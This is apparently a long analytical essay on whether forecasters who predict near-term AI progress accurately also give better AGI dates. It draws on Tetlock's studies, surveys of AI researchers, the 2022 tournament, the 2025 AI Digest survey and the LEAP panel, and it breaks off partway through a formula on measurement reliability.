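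Besides rescaling the scenario, Lifland and colleagues tried several methods of forecasting when the Superhuman AI Researcher would arrive. Extending the recent rise in AI's ability to choose promising experiments gave July or September 2027. Extending employees' own estimates of how much AI helps them gave mid-2028. The runs of the group's model that matched METR's estimate had a median of February 2027. In August, Kokotajlo, who had the earliest dates of the group, had given this milestone a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

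Cotra (2026) noted in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds rather than remaining a constant multiplier.

These revisions rely heavily on one uncertain number. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR's estimate of the acceleration ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the benchmark analysis, and fell to 1.4 when METR included other companies' models. If AI caused 80% of a 1.4-fold acceleration, measured on a logarithmic scale, it contributed a factor of about 1.3 instead of 1.7. Outsiders can't resolve this uncertainty because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

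Mowshowitz agreed that dates should move earlier but put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at slightly under 50%. He thought many forecasters were only making up for earlier failures to update, because AI companies had been describing the acceleration for months. This resembles Yudkowsky's complaint about Metaculus in 2022. The AI Futures Project's dates moved later during 2025 and then earlier three times in 2026. Three moves would all go in the same direction a quarter of the time by chance, so they are only weak evidence that the group was slow to react.

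Other forecasters revise a specific belief instead of a whole timeline. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* reports that its writer had expected AI to manage software tasks about four times longer than METR's if they were cheap and easy to check, but the real figure seemed to be about 20 times. That is an error of 2.3 doublings, or nine months of progress at one doubling every four months. The writer moved towards faster progress, but noted that AI's horizon on typical tasks inside AI companies was two or three times shorter than on METR's. Averaging the two results would have hidden the most useful finding, that AI was far ahead on only one type of task.

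### What would a sceptic have predicted?

A multiplier close to 1 favours the scenario's authors only if people with later AGI dates expected slower progress. One commenter on *Checking in on AI-2027* thought that even a hardcore sceptic would probably not have missed the 2025 targets by much more than the authors did. Another expected events to differ from the scenario only from early 2027, when its AI no longer needs people to do AI research. For someone with that view, two years of accurate coding forecasts would be almost no evidence about whose AGI dates are right. The grader wished somebody had published a much slower scenario with numbers for the same benchmarks. Without one, there is no rival forecast to compare with the authors' own, so nobody can convert the multiplier into bits of credit.

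Someone can reasonably accept the coding record and still doubt the rest of the scenario. Wiblin (2026), in *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, points out that coding is only one part of AI research and messier parts could lag behind it by many years. By July 2026 the best models had also reached the top of METR's range of tasks. METR's rule of thumb is that, at the task length where AI succeeds half the time, it always fails at about a third of the tasks, and a company can't dismiss its engineers while that is true. Forecasters with much later dates, such as Ege Erdil, who has debated the subject with Lifland, can hold those dates without disputing any of the benchmark results.

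### Graders of *Situational Awareness*

In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published *Situational Awareness*, a long essay in which he called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible". By AGI he meant AI that could do the job of an AI researcher or engineer. Unlike *AI 2027*, the essay has had several outside graders, who have used different methods.

Nathan Delisle audited Aschenbrenner's arithmetic in June 2025. Aschenbrenner had expected growth in computing power and improvements in algorithms to contribute about half an order of magnitude each per year, or a tenfold increase combined. Delisle found this pace "roughly supported", with individual models up to half an order of magnitude above or below the trend, which is equivalent to being six months early or late.

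Jamie Harris examined a wider range of claims in March 2026. Aschenbrenner's essay had implied AI revenue of about $100 billion a year, but the highest figure Harris found was about $60 billion. Harris also thought AI had met the benchmarks without the shocking leap in ability Aschenbrenner had described.

An online scorecard from the essay's second anniversary reviewed eight predictions. It marked three as on track: the growth in computing power and algorithms, the surge in investment, and models that outperform college graduates at knowledge work. Two, including AGI by 2027, were still open, and two were too early to grade. The only clear failure was the prediction that freely available models would fade while American companies' secrets gave them a lasting lead, because Chinese open models were only three to six months behind. A reader objected that the best models were still proprietary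 and that investors plainly expected them to stay ahead. The grader defended the verdict but conceded that the prediction, read more narrowly, might still come true.

The scorecard also listed in advance what would change each verdict. For example, the verdict on open models would return to "open" if the gap exceeded about 18 months for two generations in a row. The AI Futures Project could have avoided some of the doubts about its August grading by settling its list of measures in advance.

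The essay did best on investment, where spending has exceeded Aschenbrenner's projections. But someone who expects AGI in 2050 could have made the same forecast about data centres. Sceptics question his prediction that this much computing power will be enough to produce AI that can replace a researcher, and the graders had to leave that prediction open.

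## Whether near-term accuracy lasts over longer horizons

Nobody can yet test whether forecasters who are accurate about AI in the near term are also accurate about AGI ten or twenty years ahead. In politics and economics, though, researchers have collected both short-range and long-range forecasts that have resolved. A few long-range AI forecasts from 2016 have also resolved, much earlier than expected.

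Long-range forecasts may be poor whoever makes them, but people who forecast well over short horizons could still do better than others over long ones. Suppose Anna and Ben have Brier scores (lower is better) of 0.10 and 0.15 on one-year questions, and 0.22 and 0.25 on ten-year questions. Both do much worse over ten years, and Ben does no better than if he had always said 50%, but Anna is still the better forecaster. If their ten-year scores were swapped, the average would be the same, but Ben would be the better long-range forecaster despite his worse one-year record. Researchers can't distinguish these cases from averages alone, so they have to follow the same people, or at least the same groups, over both horizons.

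### Political forecasts over one to five years

The best-known evidence is from *Expert Political Judgment*, Philip Tetlock's study of forecasts by specialists in politics and economics. The specialists gave probabilities for questions such as whether a country's growth would speed up, slow down or stay the same over the next five years. Most forecasts were for 1, 3, 5, 10 or 25 years ahead. When Tetlock published his results in 2005, hardly any of the 10-year forecasts had resolved, so he compared forecasts for one or two years ahead with forecasts for mostly three to five years ahead.

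People sometimes cite the study as proof that experts can't see five years ahead. Tetlock's own description was that accuracy "declined toward chance five years out". Luke Muehlhauser, who reviewed the evidence in Open Philanthropy's *How accurate do long-range (≥10yr) forecasts tend to be*, looked up the scores and found a smaller decline than he had assumed. Converted with Tetlock's rules of thumb, they are roughly:

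| Forecasters | Horizon | Average gap between probability and frequency | Variation in outcomes predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialists in the subject | 1–2 years | 15 points | 16% |
| Specialists in the subject | mostly 3–5 years | 16 points | 13% |
| Specialists in other subjects | 1–2 years | 15 points | 14% |
| Specialists in other subjects | mostly 3–5 years | 14 points | 13% |

Accuracy fell only a little at the longer horizon, partly because it was already poor at the shorter one. The specialists' lead of about two percentage points on their own subjects disappeared, which is weak evidence that near-term skill doesn't carry over. But the lead was small to begin with, and group averages can't show whether the best individuals stayed ahead.

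Results from the Good Judgment Project are more encouraging. Open Philanthropy's review includes an unpublished chart of how well the project's forecasters could tell which events would happen. Just before questions closed, ordinary forecasters and superforecasters were both nearly always right. About 375 days before closing, ordinary forecasters did no better than chance, while superforecasters did much better than chance and about as well as they did 125 days before closing. A group with a good short-range record therefore kept its lead as the horizon grew. However, most of the project's forecasts covered only one to six months, and even 375 days is short compared with the horizons of most AGI forecasts.

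### Nuclear weapons and borders over 25 years

Tetlock had also asked a few people for forecasts over 5, 10 and 25 years, 13 of them in 1988 and 34 in 1997. By 2022 all of these had resolved. Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics*, scored them on which countries would declare themselves nuclear powers and, for the 1997 group, which would have their borders change or lose territory to a secession. They counted people as experts if they had worked or published on the subject. The average Brier scores were:

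| | 5 years | 10 years | 25 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear weapons, experts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| Nuclear weapons, others | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.08 |
| Nuclear weapons, always predicting no change | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Borders, experts | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, others | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.15 |
| Borders, always predicting no change | 0.10 | 0.13 | 0.23 |

Everyone was less accurate at longer horizons, but the nuclear experts were more accurate than the others at five years, and their lead was larger at 25. The border experts had no lead at any horizon. *Exploring the limits on Meliorism* (2024), a reply to commentators by the same researchers, uses another measure, the chance that a forecaster rated an event that happened as more likely than one that didn't. Between 5 and 25 years, it fell from 0.98 to 0.97 for nuclear experts and from 0.93 to 0.89 for the others. On borders, it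 fell from 0.86 to 0.75 for everyone.

Tetlock and colleagues suggest that accuracy fades more slowly for forecasters who do better early on. That would support using near-term records to judge AGI dates, but the evidence is thin. They compared experts with non-experts, and did not check whether the individuals with the best five-year scores also had the best 25-year scores. The horizons also overlap, so one insight could count several times. Pakistan tested nuclear weapons in 1998, and anyone who foresaw this in 1997 earned credit at 5, 10 and 25 years.

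There were few events to predict, since only India, Pakistan and North Korea became declared nuclear powers. The experts gave each of them an average chance of 71% to 75% over 25 years, while the others gave 51% to 54%. To give forecasters a fair chance, the researchers had chosen things that, unlike AI, change slowly, and 65% of all the answers were zero.

In 1997 the nuclear experts gave a 5% chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat within ten years, and the other forecasters gave 13%. Nobody did, so the experts scored better. If there had been a nuclear war by 2007, the experts would have had the worse Brier score on their 10-year and 25-year forecasts of nuclear war, at 0.85 against 0.73 for the others. Judging AGI forecasters by their near-term records has the same weakness, because someone who thinks a sudden jump in AI is very unlikely will have a better record than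 someone who thinks it more likely, every year until one happens.

The two groups gave nearly the same chance of nuclear use within 50 years (29% for the experts and 30% for the others), so knowing which group had the better record doesn't help with that question.

### Following the same economists

The closest thing to a test of individual forecasters comes from economics. Rich and Tracy (2024), in *All Forecasters Are Not the Same*, followed participants in the European Central Bank's quarterly survey of professional forecasters from 1999 to 2018. Participants forecast growth, inflation and unemployment for the coming year and the year after. Depending on the question, between 21 and 34 people had made the 50 forecasts that Rich and Tracy required.

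Rich and Tracy found that economic forecasters who did better than their peers on one variable and horizon tended to do better on others too, but most of the ranking changed with economic conditions. Some forecasters were relatively accurate in calm periods and others in volatile ones, and these strengths tended to hold across variables and horizons. Most AI forecasters' records come from 2025 and 2026, when progress was fast. If the same pattern holds for AI, the top-ranked AI forecasters might not stay on top in a slower period, even on questions with horizons no longer than those they have already answered.

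Short-range and long-range forecasting may also attract different people. *Do financial analysts providing long-horizon forecasts accurately forecast near-term earnings?* reports that analysts who forecast earnings further ahead were less accurate about near-term earnings, though this was less true of experienced analysts. The study does not show whose long-range forecasts were better, but it suggests that someone with the best near-term record may have earned it by concentrating on the near term.

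### Forecasting websites

Websites where anyone can make predictions have far more data, but it's harder to interpret. In *Range and Forecasting Accuracy*, niplav analysed about 45,000 forecasts from Metaculus and a similar number from PredictionBook, an older and less formal site. Their horizons ranged from one day to ten years. Across all forecasts, the correlation between horizon and Brier score was 0.02 on Metaculus and −0.02 on PredictionBook, so longer-range forecasts were hardly any worse. But among forecasts on the same question, those made closer to the resolution date were generally more accurate.

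In Charles Dillon's analysis for Rethink Priorities, PredictionBook forecasts had an average Brier score (lower is better) of 0.162 for horizons under a year and 0.140 for horizons over five years. This is probably because people ask easier questions about the distant future. One sign of this is that people were more confident on the longer questions. If their probabilities had been perfectly calibrated, they would have scored 0.138 on the shortest and 0.118 on the longest. On Metaculus, scores were worse at longer horizons, rising from 0.151 for those under a year to 0.169 for the longest.

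Dillon also found that events happened less often than forecasters expected, and that this error was larger over longer horizons. This could be a reason to push AGI dates later, but forecasters on Metaculus have underestimated progress on AI benchmarks. Which error applies to AGI is a matter of judgement.

Metaculus showed outsiders only the crowd's forecast, so Dillon couldn't track its individual users. PredictionBook showed who made each forecast. Users who had made more than 100 predictions there had an average Brier score of 0.153, compared with 0.245 for those who had made just one (lower is better), so some users were clearly better than others. Dillon did not check whether the best users over short horizons were also the best over long ones, but said somebody should.

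To learn more from old forecasts, Muehlhauser commissioned a study of at least 400 forecasts made ten or more years ahead. Many were too vague to grade, such as a 1964 prediction that by 2000 automation would include "sophisticated, high-IQ machines". Few came with probabilities, and it was often impossible to tell how a simple baseline would have scored. Some of the grading was also odd. For example, the graders marked a 1975 forecast about the antennas at space communication stations in 1985 as 13 years wrong because the antennas were already there in 1972. He concluded that we could learn little from these exercises about whether long-range forecasting works.

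### Why forecasts get worse with distance

Near-term accuracy may not last over longer horizons, partly because small errors in a growth rate compound. Suppose one forecaster expects the computing power behind the largest AI model to double each year, and another expects it to grow by a factor of 2.5. Their forecasts differ by a factor of 1.25 (2.5/2) after one year and about 9 (1.25¹⁰) after ten.

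A short record is a weak test of which forecaster is right. Suppose one forecaster predicts that a quantity will double each year, and another predicts that it will grow 2.5-fold. The true trend is doubling, but actual growth strays from it by about 25% in a typical year, independently of other years. The second forecaster will be closer to the result about a third of the time after one year, but only 8% of the time after ten. So if the trend lasts, the better forecaster's lead becomes clearer over a longer horizon, even though both forecasters' errors grow.

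Compounding also affects forecasts of dates less than forecasts of levels. If AGI needed a thousand times as much computing power as today, the first forecaster would expect it in 10 years and the second in 7.5. For a millionfold increase, they would expect it in 20 and 15 years. The second forecaster's date is about a quarter nearer, however far away AGI is. So a disagreement about growth rates that produces a ninefold gap in a ten-year forecast of computing power can leave two AGI dates only a few years apart.

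Trends don't always last, because new causes appear. Dillon expected the pandemic to have affected many predictions made in 2015 on a wide range of topics. An event like that makes everyone less accurate and can also change how forecasters rank. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that the best forecasters may be more vulnerable to such shocks because they have adapted to normal conditions.

Some subjects leave more room for new causes than others. Daniel Treisman, commenting on the 25-year study, argued that expertise helps most when causes are fairly regular, but not so regular that everyone can see them. A country needs certain technology and a strong motive to build a nuclear weapon, and specialists can check for both. Borders change for too many different reasons for expertise to help as much. Forecasts of computing power seem closer to the nuclear case, since computing power depends on chips,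 money and electricity. Nobody has a comparable list of what AGI requires, so forecasting its arrival may be more like forecasting border changes.

Forecasters also get too little practice at long horizons. Someone who makes 50 one-year forecasts can see the results next year and correct any bad habits. Dillon points out that with ten-year forecasts, it takes ten years to get the first results, and perhaps another ten to discover that you learned the wrong lesson from them. If people are good at short forecasts mainly because they get quick feedback, less of their skill should carry over to long horizons than if they are good because they understand the subject better.

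### The AI researchers of 2016

Surveys of AI researchers are the closest thing the AI field has to a long forecasting record. In 2016 Katja Grace, who runs the Expert Survey on Progress in AI, collected forecasts from 352 researchers. They gave dates for 32 milestones, from folding laundry to proving new theorems, and for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), meaning machines that do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

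The milestone dates looked impressive at first. Alexander graded them in *Through a Glass Darkly* in June 2023, though he admitted that the grading was subjective. The researchers' median dates were too early for six milestones and too late for another six. They had expected AI to write a good high-school history essay in 2023, which was exactly right by his grading. Only one milestone, beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds, fell outside their 90% range, because they had been sure AI would do it by 2023 and it hadn't.

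Their answers about human-level AI were much less coherent. In *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), Grace and her colleagues reported a median answer of 2061 when they asked about machines that could do every task, and 2138 when they asked about automating every occupation. That 77-year gap was even wider than the one in the 2023 round. Wording also affected nearer dates, but by less. When asked for the year by which AI would have a 50% chance of being able to sort unfamiliar objects into classes, the researchers said 2020, but when asked for the chance that AI could do so by 2026, they still said 50%.

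Grace repeated the survey in 2022 with the same questions and mostly different people. This time nine milestones arrived earlier than the researchers expected, eight of them outside their 90% range, and none arrived on time or late. Some had happened before the survey. For example, AI beat top poker players in 2019, but the researchers expected that in 2027. Seeing old achievements on the list may have confused them. But according to the judges, ChatGPT met another five milestones within about three months of the survey, and the researchers had expected those to take between four and ten years.

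Alexander suspects that many respondents choose a number of years that sounds reasonable rather than a date. In 2016 they thought AI would give good answers to questions with no definite correct answer in 2026, ten years away. In 2022 they said 2032, again ten years away, and AI did it that same year. Across all the milestones, the median predicted date moved three years later between 2016 and 2022. If Alexander is right, the researchers did well in 2016 partly because many of the milestones happened to be about as far away as they sounded. Their good record would then have been a poor guide even to their accuracy on the same list in 2022.

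Between 2016 and 2022, the researchers' forecasts for three milestones moved sharply earlier. In 2016 they thought AI would prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal in 2066, and in 2022 they said 2037. AI had done so by September 2026, when OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution, so the first date was about 40 years too late and the second about 11. The 2016 forecasts were about right, on average, for milestones a few years away, but badly wrong for the one placed furthest in the future. However, a 2016 forecast of 2066 can be resolved by 2026 only if it was far too late, and it would take decades to find out that such a forecast was too early. This miss therefore doesn't show that the researchers' long-range dates are usually too late.

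The 2023 survey came after ChatGPT, and its dates for many milestones were substantially earlier than those given a year before. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports that the year with a 50% chance of HLMI moved from 2060 to 2047, while the year with a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027. The task and occupation wordings still produced dates 69 years apart, so better news about near-term AI brought the dates forward but did not make the researchers' views much more consistent.

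*Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) describes a separate 2019 survey that included some of the people who had answered in 2016. Their forecasts for HLMI and for nearer milestones had not changed significantly, but only 49 of them answered about HLMI and 41 about the milestones, too few to detect a moderate change. The answers about HLMI again depended on how the researchers framed the question. Even if the forecasts did stay the same, they may be wrong.

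Alexander concluded that the surveys, Metaculus and a detailed model by Cotra had all performed poorly on the questions anyone could check, but he still thought they were better than nothing. In the 2022 survey, the order in which researchers expected the milestones correlated only weakly (about 0.1 to 0.2) with the order in which they happened. His best guess from all the forecasts was that AI able to do anything humans can do would arrive 10 to 40 years after 2023. He warned readers not to assume that bad forecasts must be wrong in the direction those readers already favoured. This warning applies whether readers expect such AI early or late, since the 2022 survey's errors don't show how far off its date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) is.

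The surveys are good evidence that AI researchers as a group can't date distant events well. We can learn almost nothing from them about whether the better forecasters in the group are less wrong over long horizons, because only 45 of the 740 respondents in 2022 had also answered in 2016, and the published results are mostly averages. Tetlock and colleagues describe an argument for assuming that some skill carries over, which is that giving good forecasters no extra weight means being certain that their past accuracy has lost all its value. The results for superforecasters and nuclear experts suggest that past accuracy keeps some value, at least in politics.

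A small test for AI may already be possible. Anyone with the individual answers from 2016 could check whether the researchers who were most accurate about the milestones due by 2023 were also less wrong about theorems, if enough of them gave dates for both. A better test will have to wait until the 2022 tournament's questions about 2030 resolve.

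## Whether accurate near-term forecasters give different AGI dates

Three projects have asked the same people for both near-term predictions and AGI dates: a tournament in 2022, an online survey about AI in 2025, and the LEAP panel. Once the near-term predictions resolve, researchers can check whether the more accurate forecasters gave different AGI dates. Only the survey's organisers appear to have published this comparison so far, and they found almost no difference.

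### The 2022 tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) from June to October 2022. Roughly half of its 169 participants were superforecasters, and the rest were experts on AI, nuclear weapons, pandemics and other threats. Participants worked in teams, and the institute offered money for persuading others as well as for accuracy. One aim of the tournament was to find out whether people who forecast well in the short term hold different views about the long term.

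By mid-2025, 38 of the 172 questions had resolved. Both groups had underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. The Forecasting Research Institute reports how much probability each group had given to what happened:

| Result | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score on QuALITY, a reading test | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
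| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If we treat each group as a single forecaster, the olympiad result favors the experts by 1.9 bits, because the probability they gave it, 8.6%, was almost four times the other group's 2.3%. The four results add up to six bits, a 64-fold change in relative weight, but only if they are independent. If their correlation is 0.5, they carry as much information as 1.6 independent results, which reduces the total to about 2.4 bits.

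Over all 38 questions, this lead disappeared. The most and least accurate groups of participants were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, which could easily be chance. Green technology is one area where the superforecasters made up ground. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines captured 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, while the superforecasters had forecast 0.32 million and the experts 0.60 million. The superforecasters expected less change than the experts did in both AI and green technology, which made them less accurate on the first and more accurate on the second. Using only the AI questions to decide whose AGI date to trust would therefore give a different answer from using all 38.

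On the full set, individual participants also failed to beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. The institute attributes this partly to questions about unlikely events that didn't happen and quantities that move slowly. Doing well on these mainly requires knowing how seldom things change, which is a rather narrow skill. Forecasters who expect little change will tend to give late AGI dates, whether or not those dates are correct. The scores did separate informed people from uninformed ones, since educated members of the public finished 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant.

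### Views on risk and views on dates

The institute also split participants into quarters by accuracy and compared their estimates of various risks by 2100. The correlations were all close to zero. Its summary doesn't make this comparison for AGI dates. People with the same view of risk can expect AGI at very different times, and someone who expects it in 2080 may think it more dangerous than someone who expects it in 2030.

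The null result for risk is less surprising given that the participants most and least worried about AI made similar near-term predictions, and so would get similar scores. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, found that the most worried made extreme long-range forecasts but ordinary short-range ones. The original report, as quoted by a commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*, describes "surprisingly high levels of agreement" between the two groups on 45 shorter-run indicators. Karger and colleagues suspect that people look for evidence to confirm their views when they are unlikely to be proved wrong soon. But someone who thinks only far more capable AI is dangerous would also have had no reason to make unusual forecasts for 2024.

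The tournament did find that participants who best predicted other participants' answers gave lower estimates of every risk. The institute is testing this skill as an early sign of whose long-range forecasts to trust, because it can be scored without waiting decades. But people tend to assume that others think as they do, so anyone whose own view is near the middle of the group scores well even without skill at judging what others think.

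We can still compare the groups' AGI dates. Hadshar, writing with the institute, reports these medians from October 2022:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the first "advanced AI" | 2060 | 2046 |
| Nick Bostrom affirms that AGI exists by 2030 | 1% | 9% |
| By 2050 | 20.5% | 46% |
| By 2100 | 74.8% | 87% |

To count as advanced AI, a single system had to pass a two-hour Turing test against a hostile judge, answer questions in many fields, solve programming problems like those used in job interviews, and quickly learn a difficult video game. The other question depends on the judgement of Bostrom, a philosopher who writes about superintelligence.

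The group that did better on the AI questions thus had a median date 14 years earlier. But this compares only two groups, and one was very small. Only nine domain experts gave a date for advanced AI, and only five answered the Bostrom question. These experts may also have been unusual. About half of the experts who entered the tournament dropped out, compared with 19% of superforecasters. And 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, where worry about AI is common, compared with 9% of superforecasters.

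Other forecasters with good records disagreed with the superforecasters. In January 2023 the forecasting group Samotsvety gave a 31% chance of AGI by 2030, compared with the superforecasters' 1%. Samotsvety used a different definition, and ChatGPT had come out since the tournament ended, but neither seems enough to explain the gap. A commenter on the institute's announcement noted that several of the strongest performers in Scott Alexander's yearly forecasting contests, including Samotsvety, gave higher risks from AI than the average superforecaster. The commenter added that this was a very small sample from overlapping communities.

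The Bostrom question will soon allow a direct comparison of the domain experts and the superforecasters. If Bostrom says by 2030 that AGI exists, the experts will score 3.2 bits better on the question, and otherwise the superforecasters will score about an eighth of a bit better.

### The 2025 survey

AI Digest's *How 2025 AI Forecasts Fared So Far* (2025) describes a survey that 421 people answered between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. They predicted the state of AI at the end of 2025 and gave the year by which they thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had a 50% chance of arriving. AI Digest's definition of HLMI covered only cognitive tasks, so it is easier to meet than the one in the surveys of AI researchers.

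Epoch AI graded the results. Some respondents had also given a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer, and the last column shows how many of those ranges did:

| Measure | When asked | Median forecast | Result | Ranges containing the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research tasks; 1 is a human expert baseline) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 87% |
| SWE-bench Verified | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 87% |
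| Cybench (computer security contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 70% |
| OSWorld | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 86% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 77% |
| Combined yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 58% |

On the five benchmarks, the ranges contained the result 81% of the time on average, which is very good calibration. On revenue, respondents were far too confident. The survey's starting figure was out of date, but Epoch AI calculated that even with the right one, the growth rates many people assumed would have led to about $19 billion at most. Respondents also expected 2% of Americans to name technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did.

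The FrontierMath forecast looks almost perfect because two errors cancelled out. Partway through the survey, OpenAI announced o3, which scored 24% on FrontierMath when the previous best was 2%. The median forecast was about 30 points too low before the announcement and about 10 points too high after it, so a respondent's score depended partly on when they answered. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* ranks Kokotajlo, who answered before the announcement, 41st overall but eighth among the 138 people who had answered by then.

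Epoch AI then compared respondents who expected HLMI by 2030 with those who expected it later. On the benchmarks, where higher scores are better, the early group averaged −0.014 (median 0.023) and the later group averaged 0.059 (median 0.088). The later group did slightly better, but a gap at least this large would appear 39% of the time if the groups were equally good (p = 0.39). Judging from that p-value, the true gap could plausibly be anywhere from a lead of 0.09 for the early group to a lead of 0.24 for the later group. Either lead would be small, since individual scores ran from about −6 to 2.

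This range allows for luck in who took part but not for luck in how 2025 turned out. Suppose everyone with an early date had predicted 50% on a benchmark and everyone with a late date had predicted 35%. Their errors would depend on the result:

| Actual score | Early group's error | Late group's error |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25 points | 10 points |
| 41% | 9 points | 6 points |
| 60% | 10 points | 25 points |

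Adding a thousand people to each group would not change any of these numbers. The real respondents with early AGI dates did tend to give higher FrontierMath forecasts. But the result landed almost exactly on the median for the whole survey, and when that happens neither group can gain much of an advantage in accuracy.

### Who answered the survey

AI Digest found its respondents mainly through its newsletter and social media. Of the 73% who said they had professional or academic experience in AI, four fifths had five years or less. Three quarters of all respondents gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to something extremely bad, such as human extinction. Some well-known forecasters, including Cotra and Peter Wildeford, had shared their answers publicly, so their followers may have copied those answers.

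The narrow range of the respondents' dates limits the comparison most. Half expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, so about four in five of the "late" group gave a date between 2031 and 2040. Nearly all respondents gave dates earlier than the LEAP experts' median for AGI, which is 2050. The survey shows that people who said 2028 and people who said 2034 predicted benchmarks about equally well, but it provides very little evidence for choosing between 2030 and 2060.

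The half of respondents with later HLMI dates predicted benchmarks about as accurately as the half with earlier dates. The AI Futures Project noted that the results would "naively" suggest that HLMI is on track for 2030, because respondents were about right on benchmarks and their median date was 2030. The same reasoning, applied only to the later half, would suggest that HLMI is on track for their later dates.

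Three of the AI Futures Project's staff, who are known for predicting early AGI dates, answered under their own names, and all three finished in the top tenth. They gained most on Cybench, where AI beat expectations, and on public concern, which rose less than expected, so a general expectation of rapid change can't explain all of their success. They did worst on questions where they had predicted too much progress. Their results are decent evidence that these three forecast well. Lifland, who ran the grading, stayed anonymous, and nobody has picked out a similar set of well-known forecasters with late dates for comparison.

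AI Digest ran the survey again for 2026 and stopped taking answers on 25 January. The questions cover the whole year, so full results can't come before January 2027. Scores on FrontierMath had already reached 94% by September. With progress this fast, the 2026 results may well show a difference in accuracy between forecasters who expect AGI early and those who expect it late, which the 2025 results did not.

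### The expert panel

LEAP is better suited to the question than the other two. Murphy and colleagues designed it to survey the same people every month, with questions on many subjects besides AI benchmarks. Its experts' AGI dates also span a much wider range than those of AI Digest's respondents.

The panel's early forecasts have mostly been too low. In November and December 2025, it forecast the best score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a set of difficult programming problems. The median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% within weeks of the survey closing, matching the median forecast for the end of 2030.

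A reader pointed out that the score came from only 15 problems. The earlier leading models had each solved one, and GPT-5.2 solved five. Luck matters a lot with so few problems, because a model with a 20% chance on each would solve five or more about 16% of the time. The reader also noted that the earlier models had solved three different problems between them, so GPT-5.2 added only two to the total. Still, Todd's large miss on the same benchmark suggests that the panel's forecast was too low for reasons other than luck.

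Within weeks, AI also came close to the panel's spring 2026 forecasts for METR's task time horizon. The three groups' medians for the end of the year were all between 3 and 3.5 hours, but the groups differed much more about when AI would reach eight hours. Superforecasters said 2028, experts 2030 and the public 2037.

Taken together, the experts' two median forecasts imply that progress was about to slow sharply. To grow from an hour and a half in April to 3.4 hours in December, the horizon has to double about every seven months. To then reach eight hours during 2030, it needs to double only once every two and a half to three years. The medians come from separate questions, so perhaps no single expert believed both. But a panelist who did expect such a slowdown would also have a reason to give a late AGI date. Scoring the eight-hour question would test this reason directly, which makes the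 question more useful for judging AGI dates than most benchmark forecasts.

The Forecasting Research Institute has written that it is "excited to identify the forecasters who were most accurate" and see what they believe about other topics, but it doesn't appear to have published any results. It already has both near-term predictions and AGI dates to compare. The spring survey asked for the dates, and 264 experts and superforecasters completed both that survey and the first one nine months earlier.

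One complication is that some LEAP questions are about what the panel will think. Panelists forecast when most of them will agree that AGI exists, so a person who expects AGI in 2032 but thinks colleagues will be slow to admit it should answer with a later year. Similarly, the 23% that experts gave to rapid AI progress by 2030 is the share of panelists whom the average expert expects to choose that scenario in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute corrected *Introducing LEAP* (2025) after readers objected that it had presented such answers as probabilities. Treating the 23% as one person's probability, as in the calculation about the two mathematical proofs, is only an approximation.

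Forecasters also change their minds. In the 2022 tournament, the superforecasters' date for advanced AI was 14 years later than the experts'. By spring 2026, the superforecasters on LEAP gave a slightly earlier AGI date than the experts there, 2047 compared with 2050. The panels and definitions differ, but superforecasters also moved more than experts when LEAP repeated a question about AI's effect on society by 2040. On a ten-level scale, superforecasters who answered twice raised their average forecast by 0.39 levels in nine months, and experts who did so raised theirs by 0.20. A study that compares people's accuracy in 2025 with the AGI dates they gave that year may therefore judge dates that the best forecasters have since changed.

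### Reasons for finding no correlation

Forecasters' accuracy may be uncorrelated with their AGI dates. If so, giving accurate forecasters more weight will barely change the average date. Their dates might still be useful, because the best forecasters could agree closely with each other even if the correlation is zero. This could happen if the worst forecasters gave both the earliest and the latest dates and the best ones gave dates in between. Researchers should therefore report how widely the dates vary at each level of accuracy, as well as the average date.

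A real relation can also disappear because the measurements are poor. Statisticians call the correlation between a measure and a repeat of itself its reliability, and

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of scores × reliability of dates)

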